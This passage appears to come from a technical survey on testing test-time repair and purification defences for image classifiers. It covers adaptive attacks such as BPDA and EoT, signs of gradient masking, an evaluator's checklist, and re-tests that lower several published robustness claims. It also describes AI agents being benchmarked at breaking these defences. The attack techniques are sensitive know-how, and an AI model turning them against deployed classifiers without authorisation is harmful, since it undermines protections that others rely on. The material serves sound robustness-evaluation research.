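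An evaluator who also counts needless rejections needs an attack that lowers the confidence. The gradient of the largest logit jumps whenever a different class takes the lead, so Chen and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation:

max Zₗ ≈ (1/τ) · log( Σ exp(τ Zₗ) ), with τ = 100

With ten classes, this is too high by at most log(10)/100, or 0.023.

For repair, let Mₗ(x′) be the highest probability that class l reaches within ξ of x′. Without a distance penalty, an exact search returns the class with the largest M. The attacker therefore needs an x′ from which some wrong class j gets further than the true class y, and can look for it by maximising

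log Mⱼ(x′) − log M_y(x′)

An attack on the base model can miss such a point. In the second version of the one-dimensional example, the clean image is at 0 and belongs to class A, both radii are 0.010, and the probability of B is 0.55 at 0.010 and 0.98 at 0.020. Suppose the probability of B also has a peak of 0.70 at −0.010 and falls again beyond it. An attacker who wants the most confident wrong answer from the base model submits −0.010. The defender's search then covers −0.020 to 0, finds 0.97 for A and 0.70 for B, and returns the right class. An attacker who takes the search into account submits 0.010, where the search finds 0.97 for A and 0.98 for B and returns B.

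If the defender also rejects inputs where repair and the base model disagree, the attacker has to fool both and can add log F(x′)ⱼ to the objective.

### Differentiating through the search

To raise Mⱼ by gradient steps, the attacker has to know how the end point z of a search moves when its starting point x′ moves. The chain rule gives the gradient of a loss L at the end point as

∇L(z(x′)) = Jᵀ · ∇L(z)

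where J, the Jacobian, contains the derivative of every value in z with respect to every value in x′. Software can compute this product without writing out J, by working backwards through the search one step at a time.

If the search takes plain gradient steps of size α, each step contributes a factor I + αH to J, where I is the identity matrix and H contains the second derivatives of what the search maximises. Over many steps, these factors can make the gradient vanish or explode. A gradient component that shrinks by 5% per step keeps 0.6% of its size after 100 steps, and one that grows by 5% per step becomes 131 times as large. Croce and colleagues list this among the pitfalls of testing defences that run an optimisation on each input.

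Memory is another obstacle, because the backward pass needs the network's internal values from every step. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) identifies memory and randomness as the main difficulties in testing purification, a type of repair that cleans an image before classifying it. A common remedy is checkpointing, in which the attacker stores only some of the values and recomputes the rest when the backward pass reaches them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) uses checkpointing to attack diffusion purifiers, which clean images with a network trained to remove noise. The attack computes exact gradients through every use of that network and approximates only the gradient of JPEG compression.

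An evaluator can also lose part of the gradient by accident. *TARO* (2026) describes this for CLIPure, a purifier that can work by optimising an image's position in CLIP's internal representation. If the code computes the search's own gradients without recording how they depend on the input, the attacker's gradient omits the second derivatives and the defence looks more robust than it is. Recording this dependence corrects the evaluation, and the paper notes that the error doesn't mean this type of defence is ineffective in general.

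### Replacing the backward pass by the identity

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced in 2018, avoids computing the Jacobian. The attacker runs the defence unchanged on the forward pass but replaces it with a simpler function on the backward pass. This function is usually the identity, which means treating J as the identity matrix. The attacker then computes the gradient at the repaired image and applies it to the submitted one.

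Chen and colleagues used this against their consistency check because its search barely moves the image. That reason is weaker for a repair search with a radius of 0.015, but a better one applies if the search takes sign steps, as PGD does. When x′ shifts by a tiny amount, the signs along the path almost always stay the same, so the whole path and the box around x′ that limits it shift by that amount too. The true Jacobian is then exactly the identity, except for pixel values that the search holds at 0 or 1.

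However, this gradient is only valid for tiny changes. It doesn't show when a slightly larger change would flip a sign and redirect the search, which can happen many times in a 500-step search. Croce and colleagues warn that BPDA can be weaker against procedures with many iterations.

Even a crude approximation of the gradient can break a weak defence. One method corrects a network's internal activations by optimisation, and its developers argued that gradients through it were too difficult to calculate. Croce and colleagues used only the gradient of the final forward pass, treating the corrections as fixed. At an attack radius of 2/255, this lowered accuracy from 34.5% to 9.5% with the same 20-step PGD, and to 5.6% with APGD, a PGD variant that sets its own step sizes.

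### Averaging over the path and over random draws

When the gradient at the end point is a poor guide, the attacker can average the gradients at all the points the search passes through. Croce and colleagues did this against a repair method from 2020 that makes a network's outputs agree on two altered versions of the same image. The method runs a five-step search at each of eleven search radii and keeps the result with the least disagreement. Its developers had tested it on images made by attacking the base network with the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack. The defence had an accuracy of 51.02% on these transferred images.

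Croce and colleagues attacked the whole defence with 1,000 iterations of APGD, using BPDA and averaging the gradients over the intermediate images. The averaging is meant to push all of these images towards a wrong class, so that the search has no good point to pass through. Accuracy fell to 3.7%. The base network's accuracy under attack is 0.0%, so the defence adds at most 3.7 percentage points and takes 518 times as long to run. The new attack differs from the old one in several ways, and the results don't separate the effect of averaging from that of attacking the defence directly for 1,000 iterations.

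If a defence uses random noise, each run gives a different gradient, and part of that gradient only helps to fool that run. With expectation over transformation (EoT), the attacker runs the defence several times on the same input and averages the gradients. Averaging n runs reduces the random part by a factor of about √n, so 200 runs reduce it by a factor of about 14 but take 200 times as much computation. One purifier that adds noise had a reported accuracy of 69.71%. Its developers had already used EoT, but they combined it with an identity approximation, which was unnecessary because every step was differentiable. With exact gradients and 200 runs per step, ten steps of APGD lowered accuracy to 33.7%.

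The evaluator should score the final images on new random draws, because an attack can overfit to the draws used to build it. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* rescored three purifiers with 32 new draws, and their accuracy changed by at most 2.6 points. Wu and colleagues' repair search starts from the received image without adding noise, so an attack on it doesn't need EoT.

Attacking the whole procedure takes a lot of computation. For one wrong class, each attack step requires a search for that class and one for the true class, which together take 1,000 forward and backward passes. With 200 attack steps for each of nine wrong classes, this comes to 1.8 million passes per image. The attacker can avoid most of these passes by shortening the search while building the attack, as Croce and colleagues did with Hedge Defense, using 5 steps instead of 20. Here, shortening each search to 20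 steps reduces the attack to 72,000 passes per image, and checking the nine results against the full defence takes another 45,000. That is feasible for a few hundred images, though an attack built on a short search may not transfer perfectly to the long one.

### Attacks that avoid the defence's gradient

The cheapest attack is a transfer attack, in which the evaluator attacks the base model and submits the resulting images to the complete defence. For the defence with a differential-equation layer, Croce and colleagues found the same kind of gap between AutoAttack's images and strongly altered ones when they limited the Euclidean length instead:

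| Attack limit | Base network under AutoAttack | Defence, AutoAttack's images | Defence, APGD's strongest images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 53.9% | 60.9% | 52.2% |
| Euclidean length, 0.5 | 59.1% | 66.8% | 58.2% |

In the first row, AutoAttack failed on 539 of the 1,000 images and so left them unaltered. If the defended network classified all of these correctly, it had to get only 70 of the other 461 right to reach 60.9%. AutoAttack also isn't designed to raise the confidence of a wrong answer once it has found one, so even its successful attacks may transfer poorly.

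For the last column, Croce and colleagues ran 100 iterations of APGD on every image with each of three losses and counted the attack as successful if any of the resulting images fooled the defence. The larger version on RobustBench fell to 65.02% under this kind of transfer, below the 66.56% its base network has without the extra layer.

Attacks can also be built on networks other than the defence's own base model. Croce and colleagues suggest also trying others from RobustBench, and *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) studies whether attacks built on one purifier or adversarially trained network transfer to others of the same kind.

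Query attacks use only the defence's outputs. The Square attack tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that improve its loss, so it needs the class scores. A defender can try to mislead such an attack by distorting the scores. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, examined a defence that makes the visible loss rise and fall in waves as the true loss falls. Their attacker alternates between lowering and raising the visible loss, switching whenever progress stops. This change lowered the defence's accuracy on ImageNet from 61.7% to 41.5%. Fu and colleagues propose a less regular distortion, which was more robust in their tests, but they note that it has no effect on attacks that use only the label.

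RayS is an attack that uses only the predicted label, not gradients or scores, so a defence can resist it only by changing which inputs get wrong labels. The attack picks a direction in which every colour value moves up or down by the same amount, and measures how far the image must move before the label changes. It then reverses the direction for blocks of values, looking for one that needs a smaller move. Against a rejection rule, the attacker counts ⊥ as a failure and keeps looking for an accepted wrong class.

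RayS is slow against repair because each query runs the complete search. Croce and colleagues used 10,000 queries in one of their tests. At 5,000 passes per query, attacking one image with that many queries would take 50 million passes, as many as repairing the entire CIFAR-10 test set once. The extra computation protects the system only against attackers who cannot run the base model themselves.

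### Signs of gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. The attacker's search then fails, and the measured robust accuracy is too high. Repair can cause this because its own search pushes a probability so close to 1 that the computer may round it to exactly 1, which makes the cross-entropy loss and its gradient zero. An attack on the gap between two logits still has a gradient to follow, which is one reason to attack with several losses.

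Several results should make an evaluator suspicious:

- A single-step attack does better than one with many steps, even though the longer attack should find everything the shorter one can. This happened in the original tests of the repair method that later fell to 3.7%.
- Attacks from a different network work better than attacks from the defence's own base model. One defence with a reported accuracy of 65.07% had this problem. Croce and colleagues attacked it directly with 100 restarts, and accuracy fell to 12.6%.
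- The adaptive attack does worse than the ordinary one, as in the original evaluations of two of the nine defences that Croce and colleagues tested.
- Accuracy keeps falling when the attack runs for longer. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, more iterations and one extra restart lowered the accuracy of one purifier by 2.5 points and that of another by 15.0, on a sample of 20 web pages. The first attack was close to its limit, but the second was not.
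- Accuracy stays high when the attack radius becomes very large. At 128/255, an attacker who controls every colour value can turn any image into uniform grey, so accuracy above chance means that the attack is missing something. For the same two purifiers, accuracy at this radius fell to 30% and 35% on ten pages. The gradients were clearly of some use, but the attack may still not have been the strongest possible.

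Odd results can have causes other than masking. In one evaluation, a defence had 67.79% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 64.64% under plain 50-step PGD, although AutoAttack is normally much stronger. Croce and colleagues traced this to the images that AutoAttack leaves unaltered.

### A checklist for the evaluator

Croce and colleagues found that the best attack varied by defence, so no fixed set of attacks can replace the whole procedure. The order below is based on their six recommendations, with a baseline first and a combined count last.

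1. Measure the clean and robust accuracy of the base model alone, on the same images and with the same limit. The defence has to beat these figures to be worth its cost.
2. Transfer attacks from the base model and from other robust networks. For every image, submit the version with the highest loss, even if it didn't fool the network it came from.
3. Run the Square attack and RayS on both the defence and the base model. If the defence isn't more robust than the base model under these, any advantage under gradient attacks is probably masking.
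4. Attack the complete defence with exact gradients, using APGD with several losses and restarts. Check that the gradient passes through every step of the search.
5. If the exact gradient doesn't exist or vanishes, use BPDA. Try the identity first, then average over the points along the search.
6. If the defence is random, average over many runs at each attack step, or fix the random seed at each step to remove the randomness.
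7. Write an attack for this particular defence, with an objective that covers every condition for a wrong answer. It should do better than all the attacks above. If it doesn't, look for a mistake in the attack before crediting the defence.
8. Count an image as a failure if any attack succeeded on it, and compare the result with the baseline.

The published results for Wu and colleagues' method cover only part of the second step, because all the attacks came from the base model and used a single objective. The seventh step, with log Mⱼ − log M_y as the objective, would be the most informative next test.

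A defence that passes every step may still fail later. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on AI agents, cites a 2020 study that broke thirteen image defences whose developers had already tested them with adaptive attacks. Developers have little reason to look for an attack that would invalidate their own result, so an independent test is worth more.

### Comparing a detection claim with the best classifier

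Before attacking a detector, an evaluator can check whether the claimed result is plausible by comparing it with the best known classifier at half the radius, as Tramèr did.

For example, the published results for a CIFAR-10 detector by Miller and co-workers (2019) imply a robust accuracy with detection of at least 75% against changes with a Euclidean length of up to 2.9. If the claim is right, someone could build a classifier from this detector that withstands attacks of half that length, 1.45, on 75% of images. The best classifier that Tramèr could find for that length reached 30%.

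Passing the test shows only that a claim isn't extraordinary, not that it is correct. Two of the 14 detectors that Tramèr examined pass, and their claims are modest. One has 66% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 79% for the best classifier at 4/255, and the other has 30% on ImageNet, compared with 55% for the best classifier. The consistency check by Chen and colleagues also passes, with 56.7% at 8/255.

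The comparison classifiers date from 2019 to 2021, and better ones exist now, but some of the detector claims still look unlikely. The claim for one 2018 detector implies a classifier with 81% robust accuracy at 10/255 on CIFAR-10. The best current classifiers reach about 75% at 8/255, and their accuracy can only be lower at 10/255. They were also trained on a lot of extra data. Tramèr's construction needs no data beyond what the detector used, so the fair comparison is with classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 alone, which makes the claim look even less likely.

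Someone might object that the implied result is unsurprising, since a very slow classifier could well be more robust than any practical one. Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to use extra computation at test time to gain robustness. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, which suggests that the limiting factor is data. This argument rests on what researchers have achieved so far, and it would no longer be convincing if a computationally intensive repair search produced a large gain under a strong adaptive attack.

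A similar check compares the attack radius with the distances between real images. One detector for handwritten digits has a claimed accuracy of at least 74% against changes with a Euclidean length of 8.9. This length is much greater than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker could therefore replace many digits with real images of a different digit, which no detector could distinguish from unaltered inputs.

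### Letting AI agents write the attacks

Many published defences have never been tested independently, because breaking a defence used to take an expert's time and researchers seldom consider breaking a single one publishable. AI agents may change this. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) collected 75 implementations of image-classifier defences and tested whether language models could break them without human help. 51 are real research code, and 24 come from a self-study course that rewrote known defences to make them easy to analyse.

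To build the collection, they narrowed almost every paper posted on a large preprint server over ten years down to 211 varied defences with public code. They could get only 46 to run. The others failed mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions, so outsiders often can't even begin to check a published defence.

The agent gets the defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images within the limit, which is 8/255 for CIFAR-10. It works in four stages. The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was the best model on real code in the first version of the study, show where it got stuck:

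| Stage | Real defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image and get class probabilities | 31 |
| Make the whole computation differentiable | 22 |
| Fool the defence with a single gradient step | 13 |
| Fool it with a many-step attack | 11 |

When the agent could run a defence but not differentiate it, the cause was nearly always a component with no simple differentiable version. In one case, the agent used the sum of the input pixels as a replacement gradient, which is useless for finding an attack. When a defence masked its gradients, the agent never found a way around the masking. The agent therefore lacked mainly the tools needed to attack defences that repair inputs.

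The mid-2025 conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports better results. The strongest combination of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the course exercises, and Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% and 79%. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so agents can probably do better now. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents have also devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

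The attempts were also cheap, costing between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence in the first version, depending on the model. At that price, developers have no good excuse for publishing a defence without having an agent attack it first. It seems reasonable to expect them to report which attacks the agent tried and where it stopped, and to treat a robustness claim without such a test as unproven. Until now, critics have had to show that a defence fails, often years after it was published.

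An agent's failure to break a defence is much weaker evidence than its success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not get 20 of the 51 real defences to run properly, and no model broke any of the 16 that use an old version of TensorFlow. A defence can therefore look robust because its code is difficult to work with. Developers who want credit for surviving an automated attack should supply code that runs and, where possible, a differentiable version of the defence.

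The benchmark's definition of success is also too coarse for rejection and repair. Carlini and colleagues count a defence as broken if its accuracy under attack is less than half its clean accuracy. Madry and colleagues' network has robust accuracy slightly above half its clean accuracy, so it counts as unbroken without any repair. A repair method that added nothing to it would also count as unbroken. The gains in dispute are often only a few percentage points, so when a defence is built on a robust network, the agent's task should be to push accuracy below that of the base model under the same limit.

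## Later repair methods and how they held up under attack

Since 2018, researchers have proposed several other goals for a repair search. In their first tests on robust CIFAR-10 networks, these methods gained about 3 to 19 percentage points at 8/255. Croce and colleagues re-tested four of them with stronger attacks, and none clearly beat its base model. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

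### Raising confidence in the predicted label

Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, put a short search in front of the base model. The model first predicts a class ŷ for the received image x. The search then looks for a nearby image z that minimises −log F(z)_ŷ, and the model classifies z. The search takes two steps of 0.15 and has no search radius, so a colour value can move by up to 0.30, almost ten times the attack radius. Clean accuracy still hardly changes, because the search only strengthens the model's first prediction.

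That is also why the method cannot repair a wrong prediction. In the earlier example of an altered horse, the model gave "deer" 0.55 and "horse" 0.40. An anti-adversary search raises the probability of "deer", so the answer stays wrong. Wu and colleagues' repair runs a search for each of the ten classes, so it can return "horse" if the search for "horse" reaches the highest probability.

One robust network's reported accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 60.53% to 79.21%, with clean accuracy unchanged at 88.25%, and five robust networks reportedly gained 19 points on average. An ordinary network's reported accuracy rose from 4.8% to 72.7% against NES, an attack that estimates gradients from up to 10,000 queries. This result is the most suspicious because the search does not change the labels, so every adversarial example for that network should still fool it.

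Alfarra and colleagues support their method with a theorem about SimBA, an attack that tries a small step in a random direction and its opposite, and keeps the one that raises the loss more. The theorem assumes that the defender takes a step along the same direction. If the defender's step is at least as large as the attacker's, the attack never succeeds. If it is half as large, the attack needs about twice as many queries when both steps are small. But a real defender doesn't know which direction the attacker chose, and the theorem covers only attackers who measure their progress by querying the defended model. The defence doesn't slow someone who attacks a copy of the base model instead.

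The paper acknowledges that any image that fools the base model also fools the defended one. It concludes that the defence's robust accuracy is at least as high as the base model's. But the first point also means that the defence's accuracy cannot be higher, so the two must be equal, apart from rare cases where a large step overshoots and changes the label.

The re-test supports this. RayS, the attack that needs only labels, lowered accuracy to 66.6% both with and without the defence. Croce and colleagues also attacked the base model with APGD and tested both models on the resulting images, which lowered accuracy to 63.7% for both. The best estimate for both is 60.53%, the accuracy AutoAttack finds on the base model. AutoAttack did badly against the defended model because the search pushes confidence close to 1, which masks both gradients and scores.

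Alfarra and colleagues answer that attackers with full access are the least realistic, and that models that tie in the worst case should be judged by how well they resist attackers who can only send queries. This argument is reasonable in general, but RayS is also a query attack. Their own label-only test gave 86.0% accuracy for both models, close to the clean accuracy of 88.0%, which suggests that they used the attack incorrectly or stopped it too early. Their method still offers some protection against attackers who rely on the scores, but a defender could probably get the same protection simply by returning only the label.

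### Moving away from every class at once

Hedge Defense can change the label, because it pushes against all ten classes together and relies on the true class being the flattest.

Wu, Pan and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which an image is a single number and there are two classes, + and −. With a slope of 1 for the true class, a slope of 9 for the wrong one, and a small bias that puts the decision boundary at 0.5 instead of 0, the scores are:

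| Image | Position | Score of + | Score of − | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, class + | 1.2 | −3.8 | −10.8 | + |
| Attacked | 0.2 | −4.8 | −1.8 | − |
| Repaired | 1.2 | −3.8 | −10.8 | + |

At 0.2, moving right lowers the score of − nine times as fast as it raises the score of +. A defender who lowers the sum of the scores therefore moves right and recovers the clean image. If the true class had the steeper slope instead, the same rule would move the image left, further into the wrong class. On a real network, Wu, Pan and colleagues found that the true class generally had the flatter slope on images the method corrected and the steeper slope on images it broke.

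However, the example uses raw scores, while the method itself uses softmax losses. The gradient of the sum of those losses is

Σ (C · F(x)ₗ − 1) · ∇Zₗ

where C is the number of classes. A step along this gradient tends to raise every class with a probability above 1/C. For the altered horse, the weight is 4.5 for "deer", 3.0 for "horse" and about −0.9 for each of the other classes. So the search tends to raise "deer" as well as "horse", and "horse" wins only if its logit rises enough to overtake.

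In the one-number example, as in any two-class problem, the softmax version strengthens whichever class is ahead, so it moves the attacked image left unless the random start lands to the right of the boundary. With a search radius of 1, the chance of that is 35%. The argument about slopes therefore doesn't explain how the method works, even if flatness and successful repair are correlated in deep networks.

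The first results also depended heavily on the attack. On a network trained with TRADES, the defence raised accuracy from 54.47% to 69.98% under a Carlini–Wagner attack, but only from 55.83% to 58.99% under PGD. On an ordinary network, accuracy under PGD stayed at 0%.

Croce and colleagues had no official code, so they wrote their own version of the defence and tested it on three robust networks with 1,000 images. One attack targeted only the base model. The other went through a shortened version of the defence and averaged over four random starts.

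| Base model alone | Defended, attack on base model | Defended, attack through the defence | Defended, worst of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63.0% | 65.9% | 61.1% | 61.0% |
| 59.2% | 65.5% | 59.6% | 59.2% |
| 45.0% | 54.1% | 45.8% | 45.2% |

The original paper reported 65.70% for the first network, and attacking the base model gives nearly the same figure. The gain disappears on all three networks once the attacker takes the defence into account.

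Wu, Pan and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They report that their method survived several attacks designed against it. They argue that such an attacker must find a whole region of wrong answers, or one where the true class is steeper, and that this is harder than finding a single bad point. They also left the defence out when building their main attacks because, they said, including it makes attacks much weaker. In the re-test, including it made the attack stronger every time. The results probably differ because the earlier adaptive attack did not account for the random start.

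Two other repair methods from 2021 use learned objectives, with similar results. One of them, AID-purifier, trains a second network to recognise attacked images, then changes the input until it looks unattacked. Its reported accuracy was 52.65%, but Croce and colleagues measured 43.8%, below the base model's 49.3%. On SVHN at 12/255, it raised accuracy from 10.5% to 29.1%, but ordinary adversarial training can reach more than 40% in that setting.

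The other method, by Mao and co-workers, takes 40 steps to make altered views of an image resemble each other and differ from other images. Its accuracy fell from 63.83% to 58.4%, one percentage point below that of its base model. An image can satisfy either method's objective and still be misclassified, so an attacker can search for a misclassified image that also satisfies the objective.

### Comparing the distance to each class

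Blau, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *Classifier Robustness Enhancement Via Test-Time Transformation*, return to one search per class, but choose the class that needs the smallest change. For each class l, the search looks for the change d that minimises

−log F(x + d)ₗ + (γ/2) · ‖d‖²

where ‖d‖ is the Euclidean length and γ sets the penalty on distance. After 30 steps per class, the defender returns the class with the shortest d.

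The method relies on robust networks having perceptually aligned gradients, which means that following the gradient towards a class tends to add features a person would recognise. For example, the search turned a photograph of a lorikeet into a "toucan" by slightly altering the wing. Blau and colleagues expect a change towards the true class to be small, because the picture already contains most of that class's features.

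This is close to Wu and colleagues' nearest confident neighbour, except that no search has to reach a fixed confidence. Instead, γ balances confidence against distance. If a search finds an exact minimum and no colour value is at its limit, the gradients of the two terms cancel there, so that

‖d‖ = ‖∇L‖ / γ

where L is the loss on the target class at the end point. The shortest change therefore belongs to the class whose loss is flattest at the end of its search. The loss becomes flat as the probability of the class approaches 1, so the rule favours classes that can reach high confidence nearby.

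It also means that the method, like the nearest confident neighbour, will probably fail to correct a confident mistake. If the attacker has already raised "deer" to 0.99, the search for "deer" barely has to change the input, so its distance is close to zero. An attacker who knows the method would try to cause such confident mistakes.

Blau and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the base classifier and applied their method to the resulting images. The method raised one network's accuracy on these images from 60.77% to 66.86%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 87.33% to 85.00%. The gain was larger against attacks that the network had not trained on. For example, accuracy rose from 35.01% to 53.02% against perturbations with a Euclidean length of 1.0. But an earlier method, which examines the decision regions around an image, had already reached 66.23% against perturbations of 8/255, with a clean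 accuracy of 87.17%.

The method lowers accuracy on clean images more when there are more classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it raised another network's accuracy under attack by 7.8 points (from 36.90% to 44.66%) but lowered its clean accuracy by 9.3 points (from 69.15% to 59.83%). By these figures, the method raises overall accuracy only if at least 55% of inputs are attacked, compared with 28% for the CIFAR-10 network.

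A faster version searches only the classes that the base model ranks highest. With ten of the 100 classes, it was more accurate than the full method on both clean images (62.47%) and attacked ones (46.09%). This suggests that the full search sometimes picks an implausible class, though Blau and colleagues treat the faster version only as a way to save time.

They also designed an attack that tries to push the true class off the shortlist. On ImageNet with a shortlist of 20, this attack removed the true class for 2.5 percentage points more images than PGD did, while the method had gained 14.9 points on the same network. However, the attack tests only the shortlist, and an attacker can also target the comparison of distances.

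A six-point gain against transferred attacks is therefore weak evidence. Hedge Defense gained 6.3 points on one network in the same kind of test, but that gain later disappeared entirely. A version of the distance method appeared in 2025 in *Class-Conditioned Transformation for Enhanced Robust Image Classification*, which presents it as a defence that doesn't depend on the type of attack.

### When attacked inputs are confidently wrong

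Repair by confidence assumes that the model is less sure of its mistakes than of its right answers. Ma and colleagues, however, start from measurements on three datasets in which classifiers often gave attacked images a wrong label with very low entropy, meaning high confidence, and stronger attacks tended to produce lower entropy. Wu, Pan and colleagues, in contrast, write that attacks usually lead to low-confidence predictions.

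Both can be right, because the answer depends on how the network was trained, how far the attacker may go and what the attack tries to achieve. Wu and colleagues' rejection experiment gives an idea of the first two. These are the shares of successful attacks in which the wrong answer had a confidence of at least 0.9:

| Network | Attack radius | Successful attacks that were confident |
|---|---|---|
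| Ordinary | 0.010 | 99.8% |
| Adversarially trained | 0.010 | 20% |
| Adversarially trained | 0.020 | 68% |
| Adversarially trained | 0.030 | 86% |

So adversarial training makes most mistakes low-confidence only at small perturbation radii. Near the radius used in training, the low-entropy premise also fits this robust network quite well.

These attacks all tried to raise the classifier's confidence in the wrong answer. An attack that stops at the decision boundary, as FAB does, produces low-confidence mistakes even on an ordinary network. The attacker chooses the objective however the defender trains the network, so a defence that relies on mistakes having low confidence is unsafe wherever an attack can find high-confidence ones.

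Ma and colleagues' repair, which raises an image's entropy before lowering it and also uses a second task, works in rounds:

1. If the loss on the second task and the entropy are both below their averages for clean images, the defender classifies the image as it is.
2. Otherwise, one step lowers the loss on the second task while raising the entropy.
3. Another step lowers both the loss and the entropy.
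4. The defender stops if both values are now below the thresholds, or if the loss is below its threshold and the label has changed. If neither is true, another round begins, up to a fixed limit.

The weights vary with the image. If V is the entropy as a share of its maximum, the first step weights entropy by (1 − V)² and the second by V², each multiplied by a constant. In the first step, an image with V = 0.1 therefore gets a strong push towards uncertainty (0.81 before the constant), while one with V = 0.8 gets almost none (0.04).

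The stopping rule probably explains part of the five-point loss in clean accuracy on the smaller of two networks. The thresholds are averages, so many clean images exceed at least one and enter the search, which can stop when the label changes. The larger network's clean accuracy fell only from 91.89% to 91.02%, while its lowest accuracy across seven attacks rose from 53.58% to 58.55%.

The smaller network's lowest accuracy rose by seven points, but the starting point was SOAP, the 2020 label-consistency method whose accuracy Croce and colleagues reduced to 3.7%. Ma and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks, including BPDA, and conclude that their method is effective. However, SOAP loses 47 points to a better attack, so a gain on top of it is weak evidence of the combination's robustness. The attack that averages gradients along the search path would be the obvious one to repeat on the two-stage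 version.

### Correcting how CLIP represents an image

CLIP classifies an image by converting it into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and comparing that with the embeddings of captions such as "a photo of a horse". In *ATAC*, Su and Balogh (2025) found that undefended CLIP averaged 0.11% accuracy over 13 datasets under a ten-step PGD attack at 4/255. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation for a model of this size, which makes repair attractive.

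Xing and colleagues' test-time counterattack (TTC) pushes an image's embedding away from its starting point. Su and Balogh object that this may take the image out of the attacker's region without moving it towards the right class. In their tests, TTC raised average accuracy under attack to 19.74% but lowered clean accuracy from 62.57% to 58.65%.

ATAC changes the embedding and leaves the image alone. The defender computes embeddings for five altered views: a mirror image and four rotations. For a clean image, the differences between these embeddings and the original point in scattered directions. For an attacked image they tend to agree, supposedly because each view undoes part of the attack. If their average cosine similarity to the mean difference is above 0.85, the defender shifts the original embedding by seven times that mean. (As printed, the formula shifts it away from the views, which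 doesn't fit this explanation and may be a sign error.)

The average accuracy under attack was 80.94%, well above ATAC's own clean accuracy of 60.20%. Su and Balogh recognise that this is odd and suggest that the attack gives away the answer. PGD moves the embedding away from the true class, so the direction of the move reveals which class that was. On six datasets, they compared attacks that reveal more or less about the true class:

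| Attack | ATAC's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD at 4/255 | 81.36% |
| PGD at 127.5/255 | 88.74% |
| PGD, stopped at the first wrong label | 54.13% |
| PGD that ignores the labels | 37.51% |
| PGD towards a chosen wrong class | 35.44% |

The result at 127.5/255 shows how weak the standard attack is here, since that radius is large enough to turn every image grey.

Su and Balogh then built two attacks on ATAC. The first triggers a correction by making the views agree, while raising the loss of the corrected prediction. On a different set of six datasets, it lowered average accuracy from 76.67% to 7.21%. The second is designed to avoid triggering the correction, and it lowered average accuracy to 24.25%. An adaptive attack that Xing and colleagues had proposed lowered TTC's accuracy from 16.46% to 1.28%.

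Su and Balogh defend ATAC by pointing out that it keeps more accuracy than TTC and takes 4.5 times as long to attack. The extra time is no real obstacle, since the attack still takes only 0.65 seconds per image. The comparison with adversarial fine-tuning is a better argument. On the same six datasets, the best fine-tuned version of CLIP in the paper averages 7.6% under ordinary PGD and 34% on clean images, while ATAC averages 57% on clean images. If ATAC's 7.21% held up under further attacks, it would offer similar robustness while losing much less accuracy on clean images. But the attacks come from the people who designed the defence, so the true figure may well be lower.

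### Repair with generative models

Generative purification uses a separate model of what natural images look like, so it doesn't need the classifier's confidence to be informative, and the classifier can be an ordinary one. Croce and colleagues re-tested a score-based version that takes ten steps towards more natural images and averages the classifier's output over ten runs. Its accuracy under attack was 33.7%, far above the classifier's own 0.0% but below what adversarial training achieves. The main current version uses diffusion models. Ma and colleagues wrote in 2025 that attacks with better gradients had significantly lowered the robustness of these purifiers, and in 2026 researchers were still working on the memory and randomness problems that make such attacks difficult. A high robustness figure for a diffusion purifier should therefore be treated as an upper limit if the attack used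 approximate gradients.

### Claimed and re-tested accuracy

The table's CLIP rows are averages over six datasets at 4/255, and Su and Balogh measured both accuracies. Croce and colleagues did the other re-tests, in a study that predates the two methods marked with a dash. Of the methods they re-tested, only the two with an ordinary base model improved on that model.

| Method | Base model | Claimed | Re-tested | Inference cost |
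|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-adversaries | 66.6% | 79.2% | 66.6% | 8 times the base model |
| Hedge Defense | 63.0% | 65.7% | 61.0% | 46 times |
| AID-purifier | 49.3% | 52.7% | 43.8% | 40 times |
| Mao and co-workers' method | 59.4% | 63.8% | 58.4% | 407 times |
| Label consistency (SOAP) | 0.0% | 51.0% | 3.7% | 518 times |
| Score-based purification | 0.0% | 69.7% | 33.7% | 176 times |
| Test-time transformation | 60.8% | 66.9% | – | 300 forward and backward passes |
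| Low-entropy method added to SOAP | 0.0% | 58.3% | – | varies by image |
| TTC, for CLIP | below 0.1% | 16.5% | 1.3% | 5.7 times |
| ATAC, for CLIP | below 0.1% | 76.7% | 7.2% | 5.1 times |
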